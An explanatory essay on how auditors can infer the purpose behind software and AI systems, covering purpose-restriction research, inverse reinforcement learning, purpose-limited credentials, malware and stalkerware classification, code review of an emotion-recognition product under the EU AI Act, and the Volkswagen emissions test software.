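Logs can often distinguish the clinic from the call centre, because they use the software differently. But logs record actions, and people can take the same action for different reasons. Privacy researchers have studied this problem in hospitals, where staff are allowed to use patients' records for some purposes but not others.

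In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing propose that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. On their account, the plan doesn't have to succeed, so a doctor who sends a record to a specialist to treat a patient has sent it for treatment even if the specialist fails.

The three researchers tested whether ordinary people use the word this way. In their online survey, 187 participants judged whether a hospital case worker who shared a record had obeyed a rule that allowed sharing only for treatment. When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut the hospital's costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The researchers acknowledge that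 the questions mentioned plans explicitly, which may have pushed people towards the planning account.

To make the idea precise, they use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The reward measures how well an action serves the purpose. A person who plans for the purpose picks a strategy that maximises the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*. The strategy must also contain no redundant actions, which the person could leave out and still serve the purpose just as well.

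The audit then takes four steps:

1. The auditor models the situation and sets the rewards for the purpose in question.
2. The auditor works out every best strategy without redundant actions, and every course of events that such a strategy could produce.
3. The auditor lists every course of events that could have left the log in hand, since logs are often incomplete.
4. The auditor compares the two lists. If they have nothing in common, the person was not planning for that purpose.

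The main example is a physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The hospital allows referrals only for treatment. An X-ray has a 0.9 probability of being clear enough for a diagnosis. Otherwise the physician has to send it to the practice, whose test works with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12.

Suppose the log shows a clear X-ray that the physician sent to the practice anyway. With γ = 0.9, an immediate diagnosis would have been worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while sending the X-ray first reduces this to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. A physician planning only for treatment would not do that, so the auditor has found a violation. But if the log shows an unclear X-ray, sending it was right for the patient, and a physician who wanted the fee would have sent it too. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". It does not trouble them much, since at worst the physician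 is doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

An auditor can learn more from many logs than from a single log. In one model, a referral earns the practice the same amount whether or not the X-ray was clear, so a physician who cared only about money would refer the clear ones too. A physician who refers only unclear X-rays for years is either planning for treatment or deliberately trying to appear to be.

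What the auditor can prove depends on how the rule is worded:

| Rule | No plan for the named purpose fits the log | Some plan for it fits the log |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | The physician broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | The physician obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

This is a problem for many AI rules, which resemble the second row. The EU ban on intimate-image generators, for example, forbids a deployer to use a system for the purpose of making such images. An auditor can use the method to clear a deployer under such a rule, but not to prove a violation. At best, the auditor can look for logs that fit the prohibited purpose and no lawful one. An exception can be easier to work with, because the auditor can try to rule out the purpose that the deployer claims. If a call centre claims that it reads its employees' emotions only for safety reasons, but its logs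 show that managers mostly open a ranking of agents by cheerfulness, the auditor can argue that no sensible safety plan would involve this.

The method requires the auditor to put numbers on everything, and it is based on the assumption that the people under audit plan perfectly. Real people make mistakes, so honest staff will sometimes fail an "only for" test, and someone who pursues a forbidden purpose clumsily may pass a "not for" test. Larger models also take much longer to check. On a laptop, the researchers' program took up to 27 seconds for a model with 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes for one with 16,250.

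Mixed purposes are harder still. An earlier version of the work, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), describes a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He prefers driving to flying, but he only has time for both events if he flies to each. His flight to Washington is not simply for the lecture, because without the meeting he would drive, and it is not for the meeting, which is in New York. The researchers found no satisfactory way to assign purposes in this case, and companies probably resemble the traveller more often than the physician. A call centre may well buy emotion software both to improve its service and to monitor its staff.

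They advise avoiding the question where possible. A hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, so that the auditor only has to check who owns the practice, or it can require a second opinion. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a later paper by the same three researchers, extended the account from actions to the use of information. The extended account would apply if a manager who had seen the emotion scores dismissed an employee and denied that the scores played any part.

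### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The physician's auditor had only two purposes to compare. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, the reward function it is pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, and it has no unique answer even when an observer sees all of the behaviour and knows it is optimal.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why observed behaviour may not reveal an agent's reward. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, then every behaviour is optimal, including the one observed. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best. Two really different goals may call for the same actions in the situation observed. The third reason is the one that matters for an audit, because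 it describes the physician with the unclear X-ray.

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Behaviour then depends on both the agent's goal and how the agent pursues it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward *R* behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises −*R*, although their goals are opposite. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here because the absurd explanation can be about as simple as the sensible one. For example, a manager who collects emotion scores for a year and never acts on them may care about the staff and be bad at helping them, or may want to watch them and be quite good at it.

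Inference becomes possible again if one adds assumptions about how the agent chooses, or observes it in more than one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with probabilities that depend on how much worse they are. Its occasional choices then carry information about how it ranks the alternatives. One setting is still not enough. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a*|*s*), then any reward of the form

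*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)]

explains its behaviour. Here λ measures how random its choices are, *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and *v* can be any assignment of numbers to states. But if one sees the agent pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, only one reward fits both, apart from a constant that one can add everywhere. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supplies a test for whether the settings differ enough.

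This gives auditors a reason to look for moments when circumstances changed. If the emotion company releases an update that reports only the average mood of a whole floor, a call centre that wants to improve working conditions has little reason to refuse it. A call centre that keeps paying for the old version, with scores for each named agent, has given auditors evidence about its purpose that a year of ordinary logs might not contain.

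The assumptions still have to be roughly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses how far behaviour can depart from the common models before the inferred reward is wrong. It starts from the premise that no simple model captures how human preferences lead to human behaviour. Courts also make assumptions of this kind. The reasonable person in section 99 of the British Crime and Policing Act can be understood as one, since it lets a court attribute to a maker the purpose that would make ordinary sense of what the maker did. That seems a sensible way to decide a case, but the assumption comes from the court, not from the evidence.

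### What a technical limit on use can enforce

Because purpose is hard to infer afterwards, a provider might try to build software that works only for the permitted purpose. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) examines how far this is possible for cryptographic secrets such as keys and payment credentials. Someone who asks an assistant to pay one invoice has to hand over a credential that could empty the account. Mittal and Thakkar construct a token that can make only one payment, up to a set amount, to one merchant, within a set period.

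The human purpose, which no mechanism can observe, is distinct from both the intended use and the admissible set. The intended use, *I*(*P*), is the set of operations that the issuer declares purpose *P* to cover. The admissible set, *A*(*P*), is the set of operations that the mechanism permits. The mechanism permits too much if *A*(*P*) contains an operation outside *I*(*P*), and it blocks a legitimate operation if *I*(*P*) contains one outside *A*(*P*). For example, a company might want a key that can sign only genuine releases of one product, but the mechanism checks only that the file's name begins with the product's name. Malware with the right file name would get a valid signature, even though the cryptography had worked correctly.

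A mechanism can enforce a limit on use in different ways. What Mittal and Thakkar call confinement makes operations outside the intended use computationally infeasible. Mediation relies on a trusted component to refuse those operations, so anyone who bypasses the component regains the full capability. Accountability allows the holder to exceed a limit on the number of uses, but doing so leaves a trace that identifies the account responsible.

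None of these verifies the human purpose. A payment of $50 to the right merchant in the right week may settle the invoice or be a bribe, and the token permits both. The same problem would arise if the emotion company issued licence keys that worked only for registered clinics. An auditor could test whether the software rejects other customers, and could compare the list of permitted operations with the company's documents. But a clinic could still point a camera at its receptionists. Mittal and Thakkar note that cryptography cannot control data once someone has it in readable form. If the software can export its scores to a spreadsheet, the licence key does not restrict who opens it.

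### Artifacts that seem to have only one use

Some artifacts do look as if someone built them for one purpose, such as an adapter trained on abuse images, or engine software that recognises an official emissions test and cleans the exhaust only during the test. It would be strange if an auditor who found one had to report that its purpose was unknowable.

The formula for overlapping distributions shows that an artifact can be strong evidence of a prohibited purpose even if it sometimes appears in lawful cases. Suppose 30% of cases are prohibited (*p* = 0.3), and the artifact appears in 20% of prohibited cases and 0.1% of lawful ones. An auditor who finds it and concludes that the purpose is prohibited will be right about 98.8% of the time. The min(*p*, 1 − *p*) limit applies in full only where the artifact is equally common in prohibited and lawful cases.

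The planning account helps explain why such an artifact is so convincing. Source code records its developers' choices, and an auditor can ask whether each component contributes to the stated purpose. In software sold only to therapists, a screen that ranks call-centre agents by mood does not. The inference is weaker than in the physician's case, though, because developers don't plan perfectly. They leave old features in place and reuse code from other products, so the auditor should ask about the screen before drawing a conclusion.

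However, auditors cannot derive the 0.1% figure from the artifact. It depends on knowing who else has such files and why, and that knowledge may be out of date or wrong. Investigators and people who build detection tools, for example, may hold the abuse-image adapter for good reasons.

The evidence an auditor needs also depends on which purpose the rule concerns. Under the "made or adapted" wording of section 72 of the British Act, the adapter can be very strong evidence. Under the ban on emotion recognition at work, the customer's purpose counts too. Software that only reads emotions from faces has an obvious function, but it works equally well on patients and on employees.

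## How malware analysts classify programs that have lawful and criminal uses

Antivirus companies often have to judge programs whose purpose is unclear even though their function is obvious. A remote administration tool, for example, lets one person operate another person's computer remotely. Support staff use such tools to repair colleagues' laptops, and criminals use them to take over strangers' machines. The security company Kaspersky (2016) describes these programs as not malicious and considers one harmless if the computer's user or a system administrator installed it, which an analyst cannot determine from the program's code.

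### Reading a program and running it

*Static analysis* means reading a program without running it. The analyst looks at the file's structure, the operating-system functions it calls, readable text such as web addresses, and any digital signature that identifies the publisher. A decompiler can turn the machine code back into something close to source code. In *dynamic analysis*, the analyst runs the program on an isolated machine and records the files it changes, the other programs it starts and the servers it tries to contact.

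Choi (2026) explains in *MARS* that packing a program, for example by compressing its code, can hide the relevant parts from static analysis, while a test run shows only the behaviour that the test environment happens to trigger. Choi's test runs lasted 60 seconds each. When monitoring failed, Choi recorded the evidence as unavailable, not as a sign that the program was harmless. Finding networking functions in a program's code shows that it can communicate, but not that it ever does.

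To classify a program, an analyst has to work out how its capabilities work together. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android app with one function that reads incoming text messages and another that sends data to a web server. Many lawful apps contain both. Here, the first function puts each message in a queue, and the phone's operating system later passes the queue to the second. No direct call connects the two functions, so a tool that follows only direct calls could miss that the app forwards its user's messages.

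The researchers warn that the same mechanism can serve a harmless or a malicious function, depending on what triggers it and what surrounds it. In their experience, AI analysts often find the suspicious code but claim more about it than the evidence supports. Their system therefore uses one AI agent to propose what a piece of code is for and another to check whether the code supports the proposal. It consults a catalogue of known attack techniques only after it has found a concrete behaviour to look up.

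In Choi's system, a language model lists claims about a program and gives each a category and a severity, and a fixed formula then adds up their weights to classify the program. A suspicious use of system functions counts 2.2 at medium severity, a network address counts 1.0, and a sign of harmlessness, such as a trusted publisher's signature, counts −1.5. Suppose a remote-support tool produces one claim of each kind. Without the signature, it scores 3.2, just above the limit of 3.025 that Choi set for one of the models, and the system labels it suspicious. With the signature, it scores 1.7 and the system labels it benign, although the tool does the same things.

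### Project Ire and later systems

In August 2025 Microsoft announced an AI agent that classifies software by itself. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the agent reverse-engineers a file, working out how the program operates "without any clues about its origin or purpose".

Automated tools first identify the file type and the parts worth examining. Other software then reconstructs the control flow graph, a map of the order in which parts of the program can run. A language model examines the important functions, calling decompilers and other tools as needed, and adds each result to a log that Microsoft calls a "chain of evidence". Before giving its verdict, the agent can use a validator to check the claims in its report against this log and against statements by human experts.

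In one of Microsoft's examples, a program looked for running antivirus software and shut it down. The agent found the code that did this and correctly classified the program as malicious. It also suggested that another function might be meant to obstruct analysts, but the validator marked that claim as unsupported. Microsoft's engineers later fixed the error by updating the decompiler's rules. Because the report listed its claims separately, a reader could reject the unsupported claim and still accept the classification.

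Microsoft tested the agent on Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system work with hardware, and on nearly 4,000 "hard-target" files. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from Microsoft's rounded figures.

| | Windows drivers | Hard-target files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious files that the agent flagged (recall) | 83% | 26% |
| Share of flagged files that were malicious (precision) | 98% | 89% |
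| Share of benign files that the agent flagged | 2% | 4% |
| Share of all files that were malicious | about half | about half |
| Share of unflagged files that were malicious | about one in six | about one in two |

Malware was about equally common in both tests, so the gap in recall must come from the files themselves. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers are known to use, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. None of Microsoft's other automated systems had been able to classify the hard-target files, which were waiting for a human expert, so the easy cases had already been filtered out. The hard-target files were also newer than the training data of the agent's language models, whereas that data may have included information about some of the known drivers.

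The agent was still usually right when it flagged a hard file. But when it cleared one, the chance that the file was malicious fell only from a little over half to about half. An auditor who uses such a tool on difficult products should treat a clean result as almost no evidence that a product is harmless.

Microsoft attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of a "computable validator" for malware. A programmer can run a test to see whether a bug fix works, but only expert review can confirm that a file is malicious, and features such as protection against reverse engineering occur in both malicious and legitimate software. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025) adds that AI has particular trouble judging intent when a program's behaviour is ambiguous or dual-use. Experts also make mistakes. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, a Microsoft research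 manager says that the company's AI agent was right in several disagreements with a human expert.

Tests on later models give another reason for caution. In 2026 Choi gave six language models static evidence on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The models were 86% to 96% accurate when asked for a direct verdict. The system of scored claims was less accurate with every model, at 71% to 88%, but it showed readers how each claim affected the result.

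Choi then trained a simple classifier without any code, using only the type of processor, the file's size, the randomness of its bytes, and whether it was packed or signed. Averaged over malicious and benign files, its accuracy was 93.6% on Windows programs, compared with 92.4% for the language models' direct verdicts. On Linux it was 88.8%, compared with 90.9%. Much of the classifier's accuracy came from an accidental pattern in the collection, in which 88% of the programs for older 32-bit Windows processors were malicious but only 14% of those for 64-bit ones. A high score on such a test therefore does not show that a model's verdicts are based on what the programs do. Choi also notes that the benign programs did not fully cover administrative tools and potentially unwanted software, whose purpose is hardest to judge. If a vendor offers an auditor a detector of prohibited AI systems, the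 auditor should ask how many lawful systems that resemble prohibited ones were in the test.

### Cobalt Strike

Project Ire works without information about a file's origin, but for some programs the origin is decisive. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for penetration testing, in which security staff look for weaknesses in a network by attacking it with the owner's permission. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, criminals have used pirated and unlicensed copies since the mid-2010s to break into networks and spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A company can use a scanner that recognises the code to detect Cobalt Strike on its network, but not to determine whether a hired tester put it there.

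In the last week of June 2024, the agency led an international operation against the unlicensed copies. Police and their partners acted against 690 instances at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries, and had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week. *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024), published by the tool's owner, Fortra, explains that police flagged internet addresses associated with criminal activity and domain names used by criminal groups, so that service providers could disable the copies there. They relied on these links to criminal activity rather than on closer analysis of the software. The work took more than two and a half years, and the private partners shared almost 1.2 million indicators of compromise, which are traces that point to an intrusion.

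The right test is whether the network's owner agreed to the tool's use, and an investigator has to find that out from contracts and people. Checking for a licence is more convenient, because the seller should know who has one, but it is less accurate. A licensed tester can turn the tool on a network without permission, and a student who practises with a pirated copy on a home computer is breaking copyright law but not attacking anyone.

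### Apps for spying on a partner

Stalkerware is software that monitors someone's phone or computer without their knowledge or consent. Much of it has the same functions as parental-control apps. In 2018 Chatterjee and colleagues studied apps that people use to spy on their partners. Many of those they found outside the official app stores were sold for monitoring children or employees. They called an app "dual-use" if it was designed for a legitimate purpose but an abuser could misuse it.

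In *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025) looked for features that separate the two kinds. They compared 20 parental-control apps from the Google Play Store with 20 that parents must download from the seller's website. Both groups requested some of the most powerful permissions at similar rates. For example, 16 of the website apps and 15 of the store apps asked for administrator rights over the phone, which make an app harder to remove.

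The two groups of apps differed far more in concealment. Seventeen of the website apps disguised their names, for instance as "WiFi Service", and none of the store apps did. The researchers also looked for features useful to a parent but of little use for spying on a partner, such as time limits and content filters. Every store app had some, but five of the website apps had none. A developer planning a product for parents would probably have included such features, so this test resembles the planning account of purpose that Tschantz and colleagues proposed. Twelve of the website apps also advertised that they could monitor dating apps such as Tinder, whose users must be at least 18.

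The contrast in concealment partly reflects the store's rules. Google forbids disguised apps, so sellers must offer them elsewhere. Some parents may also want a hidden app because their child keeps removing the visible one. Google's approval does not settle whether an app is stalkerware either, since three of the store apps, including the popular Life360, matched published indicators of stalkerware.

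Antivirus products have become better at finding the overt kind. AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025) tested 13 products against 17 commercial stalkerware apps for Android. Malwarebytes found all 17, four other products missed only one, and Google's built-in scanner found just over half. The digital-rights group EFF, which worked on the 2025 test, says that in a similar test in 2021 only G Data found everything, and the next best products found 80% to 85%. G Data found 65% in 2025. The two tests may not have used the same apps, but the drop suggests a good result can go out of date within a few years.

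The testers chose apps that people buy for covert monitoring, so these figures do not measure how well the products deal with dual-use apps. When the products detected an app, most displayed only a general warning such as "Threat detected". A victim needs more detail, because deleting the app may alert the abuser.

### Labels between "malware" and "harmless"

Security companies can sort programs into more than two classes. Kaspersky (2016) uses "riskware" for legitimate programs that can do damage if someone malicious uses them, including remote administration tools and password managers. This lets Kaspersky warn about a capability without accusing anyone. The term is not standardised, though. Google uses it for apps that disguise what they do to get past app stores and users, which is much closer to an accusation.

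Microsoft has two labels for software it considers less severe than malware. One is *unwanted software*, which takes choice or control away from the user, for example by hiding when it is active, installing itself without permission or making itself hard to remove. Software that stores or transmits a user's activities must give notice and get consent, and should not include an option to hide that it does so. An analyst can count that option against a program without showing that anyone has used it.

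*Potentially unwanted applications*, which Microsoft says are not malware, include programs that insert advertisements into web pages and installers that offer unrelated software from other companies. Microsoft applies the label to file-sharing torrent programs and cryptocurrency miners only on company computers. It explains that a miner may be harmless in itself but still unauthorised on a company's network, where it uses up computing resources. Microsoft also applies the label to programs with a poor industry reputation, meaning that other trusted security companies already detect them. That is reasonable as a warning, but an auditor should not count the resulting agreement between companies as several independent findings.

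Google's *Malware*, a policy for Android developers, replaces some questions about purpose with facts that an analyst can check. It allows monitoring apps only if their makers design and market them exclusively for watching children or employees. Such an app must declare itself a monitoring app in a file that the system can read, show a permanent notification while it runs, and have an icon that clearly identifies it. An analyst can check all three within minutes. But the policy also forbids using such apps to track anyone else, such as a spouse, "even with their knowledge and permission", and an analyst cannot tell from the app whom it is used to track.

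Google can classify an app that downloads other apps as a "hostile downloader" if it has observed at least 500 of the app's downloads and at least 5% of the downloaded apps are harmful. This rule doesn't depend on the developer's intention, but Google needs records from many phones to apply it, and a new app has none.

### False alarms in package registries

Programmers share reusable code through public registries. The main one for Python, PyPI, hosts nearly 640,000 packages, according to *CHASE* (2026). Anyone can upload a package, and attackers take advantage of this, so automatic scanning seems an obvious defence.

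*A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, 2022) reports interviews with people who run the Python package registry, who considered even one false alarm per 10,000 harmless packages too many. The tools it tested raised false alarms on 15% to 97% of harmless packages. Stricter settings reduced the false alarms, but the tools then missed too much malware to be useful. An informal arrangement did work, with outside researchers scanning the registry and reporting what they found.

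Crude rules cause many of the errors. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a harmless package that three leading scanners all flagged, mainly because it contained links they classified as suspicious.

Newer tools do much better. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a scan of 64,348 packages that flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstration packages that people had uploaded as tests, and six were pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages in which another tool found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms per day. Both tools still exceeded the limit that the administrators had given Vu, with roughly five and eight false alarms per 10,000 packages, respectively, but one person could easily review two false alarms a day.

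The false alarms in *PyFEX* (2026) are more relevant to purpose. Over 90 days from August 2025, this scanner flagged 222 packages, and its developers confirmed 212 as malicious. Eight of the other ten were aggressive but harmless software, such as scripts that IT departments use to stop programs or change network settings. The scanner described the behaviour of these eight correctly but got their purpose wrong.

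The scanner also made the opposite mistake, classifying as benign some brute-force password-guessing tools that PyPI's security team had removed. A security tester might well want such a tool. The disagreement may have been about what a public registry should host. If so, better code analysis would not resolve it.

### What carries over to AI systems

Malware analysts can classify most programs without knowing the author's intent because they can use harm to the computer's owner, without the owner's consent, as a proxy for purpose. They can classify a program that locks a stranger's files and demands money without asking why someone wrote it. The likely victim is the owner of the computer the program runs on, and many signs of missing consent, such as a disguised icon or an uninstaller that doesn't work, are in the program itself.

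Many AI prohibitions have no such proxy inside the file. A call centre that uses emotion recognition software on its staff owns the computers, installed the software deliberately and can remove it at any time, so the software could meet all of Microsoft's criteria. But the ban protects the employees in front of the cameras, and even their consent would not make the practice lawful. Google's rule about spouses is the closest parallel because it also depends on a relationship between people, and a scanner cannot detect whether two people are married.

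Google's declarations could still be worth copying. A regulator could require emotion software to state its permitted setting in a configuration file and to show a notice to everyone whose face it analyses. These measures would not prove that a customer used the software lawfully. But if a seller offered a version without the notice, an auditor could treat the omission in much the same way that a malware analyst treats a disguised icon.

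Tracing the operators, as the police did with Cobalt Strike, is an option mainly where the AI provider hosts the system itself.

AI auditors also lack examples to learn from. Choi could download hundreds of malicious programs, already sorted into families, from a public collection. Nobody could have assembled an equivalent collection for Article 5 of the EU AI Act in early 2026, when no authority had announced any action under it. Anyone building a detector of prohibited AI systems then would have had to decide which examples were unlawful, and the detector would have learned that person's reading of the law.

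## Reading the code and dependencies of an AI system

Suppose the emotion company lets an auditor read its repository, which holds the product's source code and a history of every change. The company says it built the product for therapists. The auditor wants to know whether the code fits that account, or whether someone also designed the product to monitor staff. Since the clinic and the call centre receive the same files, the auditor will learn about the company but almost nothing about either customer.

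### The dependency list

A Python project usually names its dependencies in a short text file, which makes it a cheap place to start. Suppose one line of the file reads `deepface`. DeepFace is a free library for analysing faces, and its developer, Serengil, in *deepface*, documents these functions among others:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `verify` | Checks whether two pictures show the same person |
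| `find` | Searches a folder of pictures for a given face |
| `analyze` | Estimates age, gender, race and emotion |
| `stream` | Recognises and analyses faces live from a webcam |

A programmer installs all of them with one command. The same line would therefore appear in the dependency list of an app that matches users with celebrities they resemble (one of Serengil's own suggestions), an age check for a website, and a tool for watching employees. It shows only that the product would be capable of any of these things with a few more lines of code.

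The auditor also learns little if the line is missing, because the company may have trained its own model, copied someone else's code into its own folders, or sent the video to an outside service for analysis.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a fuller inventory of a product's components. It typically records each component's name, version and supplier, and which components depend on which others. The basic fields do not include the product's purpose. Companies use these inventories mainly to find out quickly whether a newly discovered security flaw affects them, and they don't need to know the purpose for that.

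An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets, and the common formats include fields for their purpose. CycloneDX lets a supplier attach a model card, a short description of a model, with a field for intended use cases. SPDX has a field for the intended use of a dataset and another for the domain in which a model can be used. These fields are optional and the supplier fills them in, so an auditor should treat an entry like any other statement by the provider. It may count towards the intended purpose under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, but it is weak evidence of what customers do. An entry also describes a component rather than the whole product, so "facial analysis" would be accurate for DeepFace in all three of the products above.

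Old versions of the inventory can be more useful than the current one. If software for connecting to a personnel system first appears in the March release, the auditor knows which month's changes and messages to ask for.

### From function calls to the appraisal database

The auditor next searches the code for calls to DeepFace. A call to `analyze` that requests only emotion shows that the product infers emotions from faces, which is one element of the workplace ban. If the call also requests age, gender and race, the auditor should ask why, because Article 5(1)(g) prohibits, with some exceptions, systems that infer people's race from biometric data. The programmer may simply have copied the example in DeepFace's documentation, which requests all four. A call to `find` would mean that the product also recognises individuals, so the auditor should ask whose pictures are in the folder it searches.

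DeepFace sorts facial expressions into seven labels: angry, fear, neutral, sad, disgust, happy and surprise. The labels are the same for patients and employees, so they don't reveal where a product will be used. The company's own code may rename them in a way that does. A product that changes "angry" to "unfriendly to customer", for example, fits a call centre much better than a therapist's office. Labels such as fatigue or pain can take a product outside the ban on inferring emotions. The auditor still has to trace each label on the screen back to the model's output, because a product that displays "tired" whenever the model returns "sad" is inferring sadness.

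A threshold is the score at which the software does something. Suppose it raises a flag when the anger score stays above 0.7 for ten seconds. A therapist and a supervisor might both want that flag, so the threshold alone doesn't reveal the system's purpose. The auditor should look at who receives the flag and over what period the software averages the scores. An average per therapy session fits the company's account, but an average per shift that goes to a team leader does not fit it well.

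If the product uses a language model to write summaries, its system prompt may be the clearest evidence of its purpose in the repository. A prompt like "Summarise the patient's reactions for the treating therapist" supports the company's account, while one like "List the agents whose mood fell this week and suggest points for their next appraisal" contradicts it. The auditor should still check whether the software ever loads that prompt and whether customers can replace it.

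An auditor can often learn more about a system's purpose from its connections to other systems than from its image-processing code. If the code can open a database of staff appraisals, the auditor first needs to know whether it reads data from there or writes data to it. A clinic's software might read names from a personnel system so that therapists can log in, which is harmless. Code that writes an emotion score next to an employee's number is more suspect, because therapy does not require it.

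In a large product, data may pass through dozens of files between the camera and the database. *Taint analysis* tools mark a piece of data where it enters a program and track everywhere it goes. In *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs*, Meng, Yan and colleagues (2024) combined taint analysis with language models to check whether ready-made components of Android apps leak users' data and whether they handle it according to their privacy policies. An auditor could use the same technique to track an emotion score.

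If the score ends up in an appraisal record, the auditor can report that the company built a way to use emotion scores in managing staff. That is strong evidence against the claim that the product is "only for therapists". However, the connection may be left over from an abandoned trial, which the repository's history might show. The score may also come from someone else's face, not the employee's. For example, a clinic could appraise its therapists by how much their patients' moods improve. The software would then infer only the patients' emotions, so the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though the result affects a therapist's job.

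### How well researchers have inferred purpose from code

The walk-through relies on judgement at every step, and the best evidence of how often such judgements are right comes from research on Android apps. An app may request a phone's location for a map, for advertising or for several other reasons, and the permission request looks the same each time.

*Understanding the Purpose of Permission Use in Mobile Apps* (2017) describes a way to tell these uses apart. The researchers extracted features from each app's code, including the words in it, and trained a classifier to assign a purpose. One version used only static analysis, and another relied mainly on dynamic analysis. An earlier static version was right about 85% of the time for location and 94% for contact lists, and the text in the code alone accounted for much of that accuracy.

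*Why Are They Collecting My Data?* (2018) presents MobiPurpose, a system that analyses the messages apps send over the internet. It splits each message into pairs of a name and a value, such as a field called "lat" and a latitude, then infers what kind of data each pair contains and why the app collects it. It bases these inferences on the names that developers choose, for instance in web addresses, and on outside information about the app and the server. On test data labelled by ten experts, its average precision across 19 categories of purpose was 84%.

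Bui, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps*, rebuilt this method and tested it on 1,413 samples from the MobiPurpose data. They merged the categories into five: providing a service, personalising it, security, providing advertisements, and marketing analytics. Precision averaged 81%, and the classifier found an average of 78% of the cases in each category. It did best on advertising and worst on personalisation, which is hard to distinguish from providing the service. In one example, a flight-booking app sent a customer's identifier to its own server, and they inferred from the words "analytics" and "visits" in the server address that the purpose was marketing analytics.

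They also recorded whose purpose the data serves, separately from the purpose itself. An analytics firm that receives data may use it for the app's maker or for itself. The same distinction applies to the emotion product, since "improving wellbeing" could describe a service to the employee or a report to the employer.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with human experts, who did not know what the developers wanted. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the experts labelled the purposes correctly and that the names of variables and servers clearly reflect what developers intend, as good engineering requires. If a developer chose a misleading name, the experts and the classifier could make the same mistake, and their agreement would count as a success.

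That assumption is reasonable for ordinary apps, whose developers mostly have no reason to disguise a variable, but much less so for a company that expects an audit and could face a heavy fine. Renaming `agent_mood_rank` to `m17` takes seconds, and many companies run tools that shorten all names automatically before release, for reasons unrelated to concealment. An auditor should therefore ask for the original source code and its history, and should give a revealing name more weight than a bland one, since `m17` could stand for anything but hardly anyone writes `agent_mood_rank` in a therapy product by accident.

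### Language models as classifiers under the AI Act

An auditor could ask a language model whether a system is prohibited, since the model can read a repository far faster than a person. Recent benchmarks test language models on the AI Act, but with easier questions than the one an auditor has to answer.

The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) includes a task in which a model classifies AI systems as prohibited, high-risk, limited risk or minimal risk. Reported scores for high-risk systems range from 0.82 to 0.88 out of 1, although the researchers present the exercise as a demonstration and not a full evaluation. The more important limitation is that the prompt gives the model the system's role, domain, type, input data and intended use. For example, once someone has identified the intended use as monitoring the mood of call-centre staff, most of the auditor's work is done, and the model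 only has to match a description with a legal category.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) begins even later in the process, after the system's class has been settled. It tests whether language models can judge compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight.

Neither result shows that a language model could infer a purpose from code. A good test would give the model repositories with the product descriptions removed, including pairs of products that share most of their code but have different uses. Until someone runs such a test, an auditor can reasonably use a language model to locate the relevant calls, labels and connections and then check each one by hand, but the model's overall conclusion about the system's purpose deserves much less trust.

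### The emissions test in the car software

The most convincing case of reading a purpose from code is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating in emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected when they were being tested and kept their emissions low. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

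Regulators test a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, such as an American one that lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. The schedules are public so that anyone can repeat a test fairly, but this also lets manufacturers program cars to recognise them. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out how Volkswagen's cars did this and then searched for the same mechanism in hundreds of versions of the engine software.

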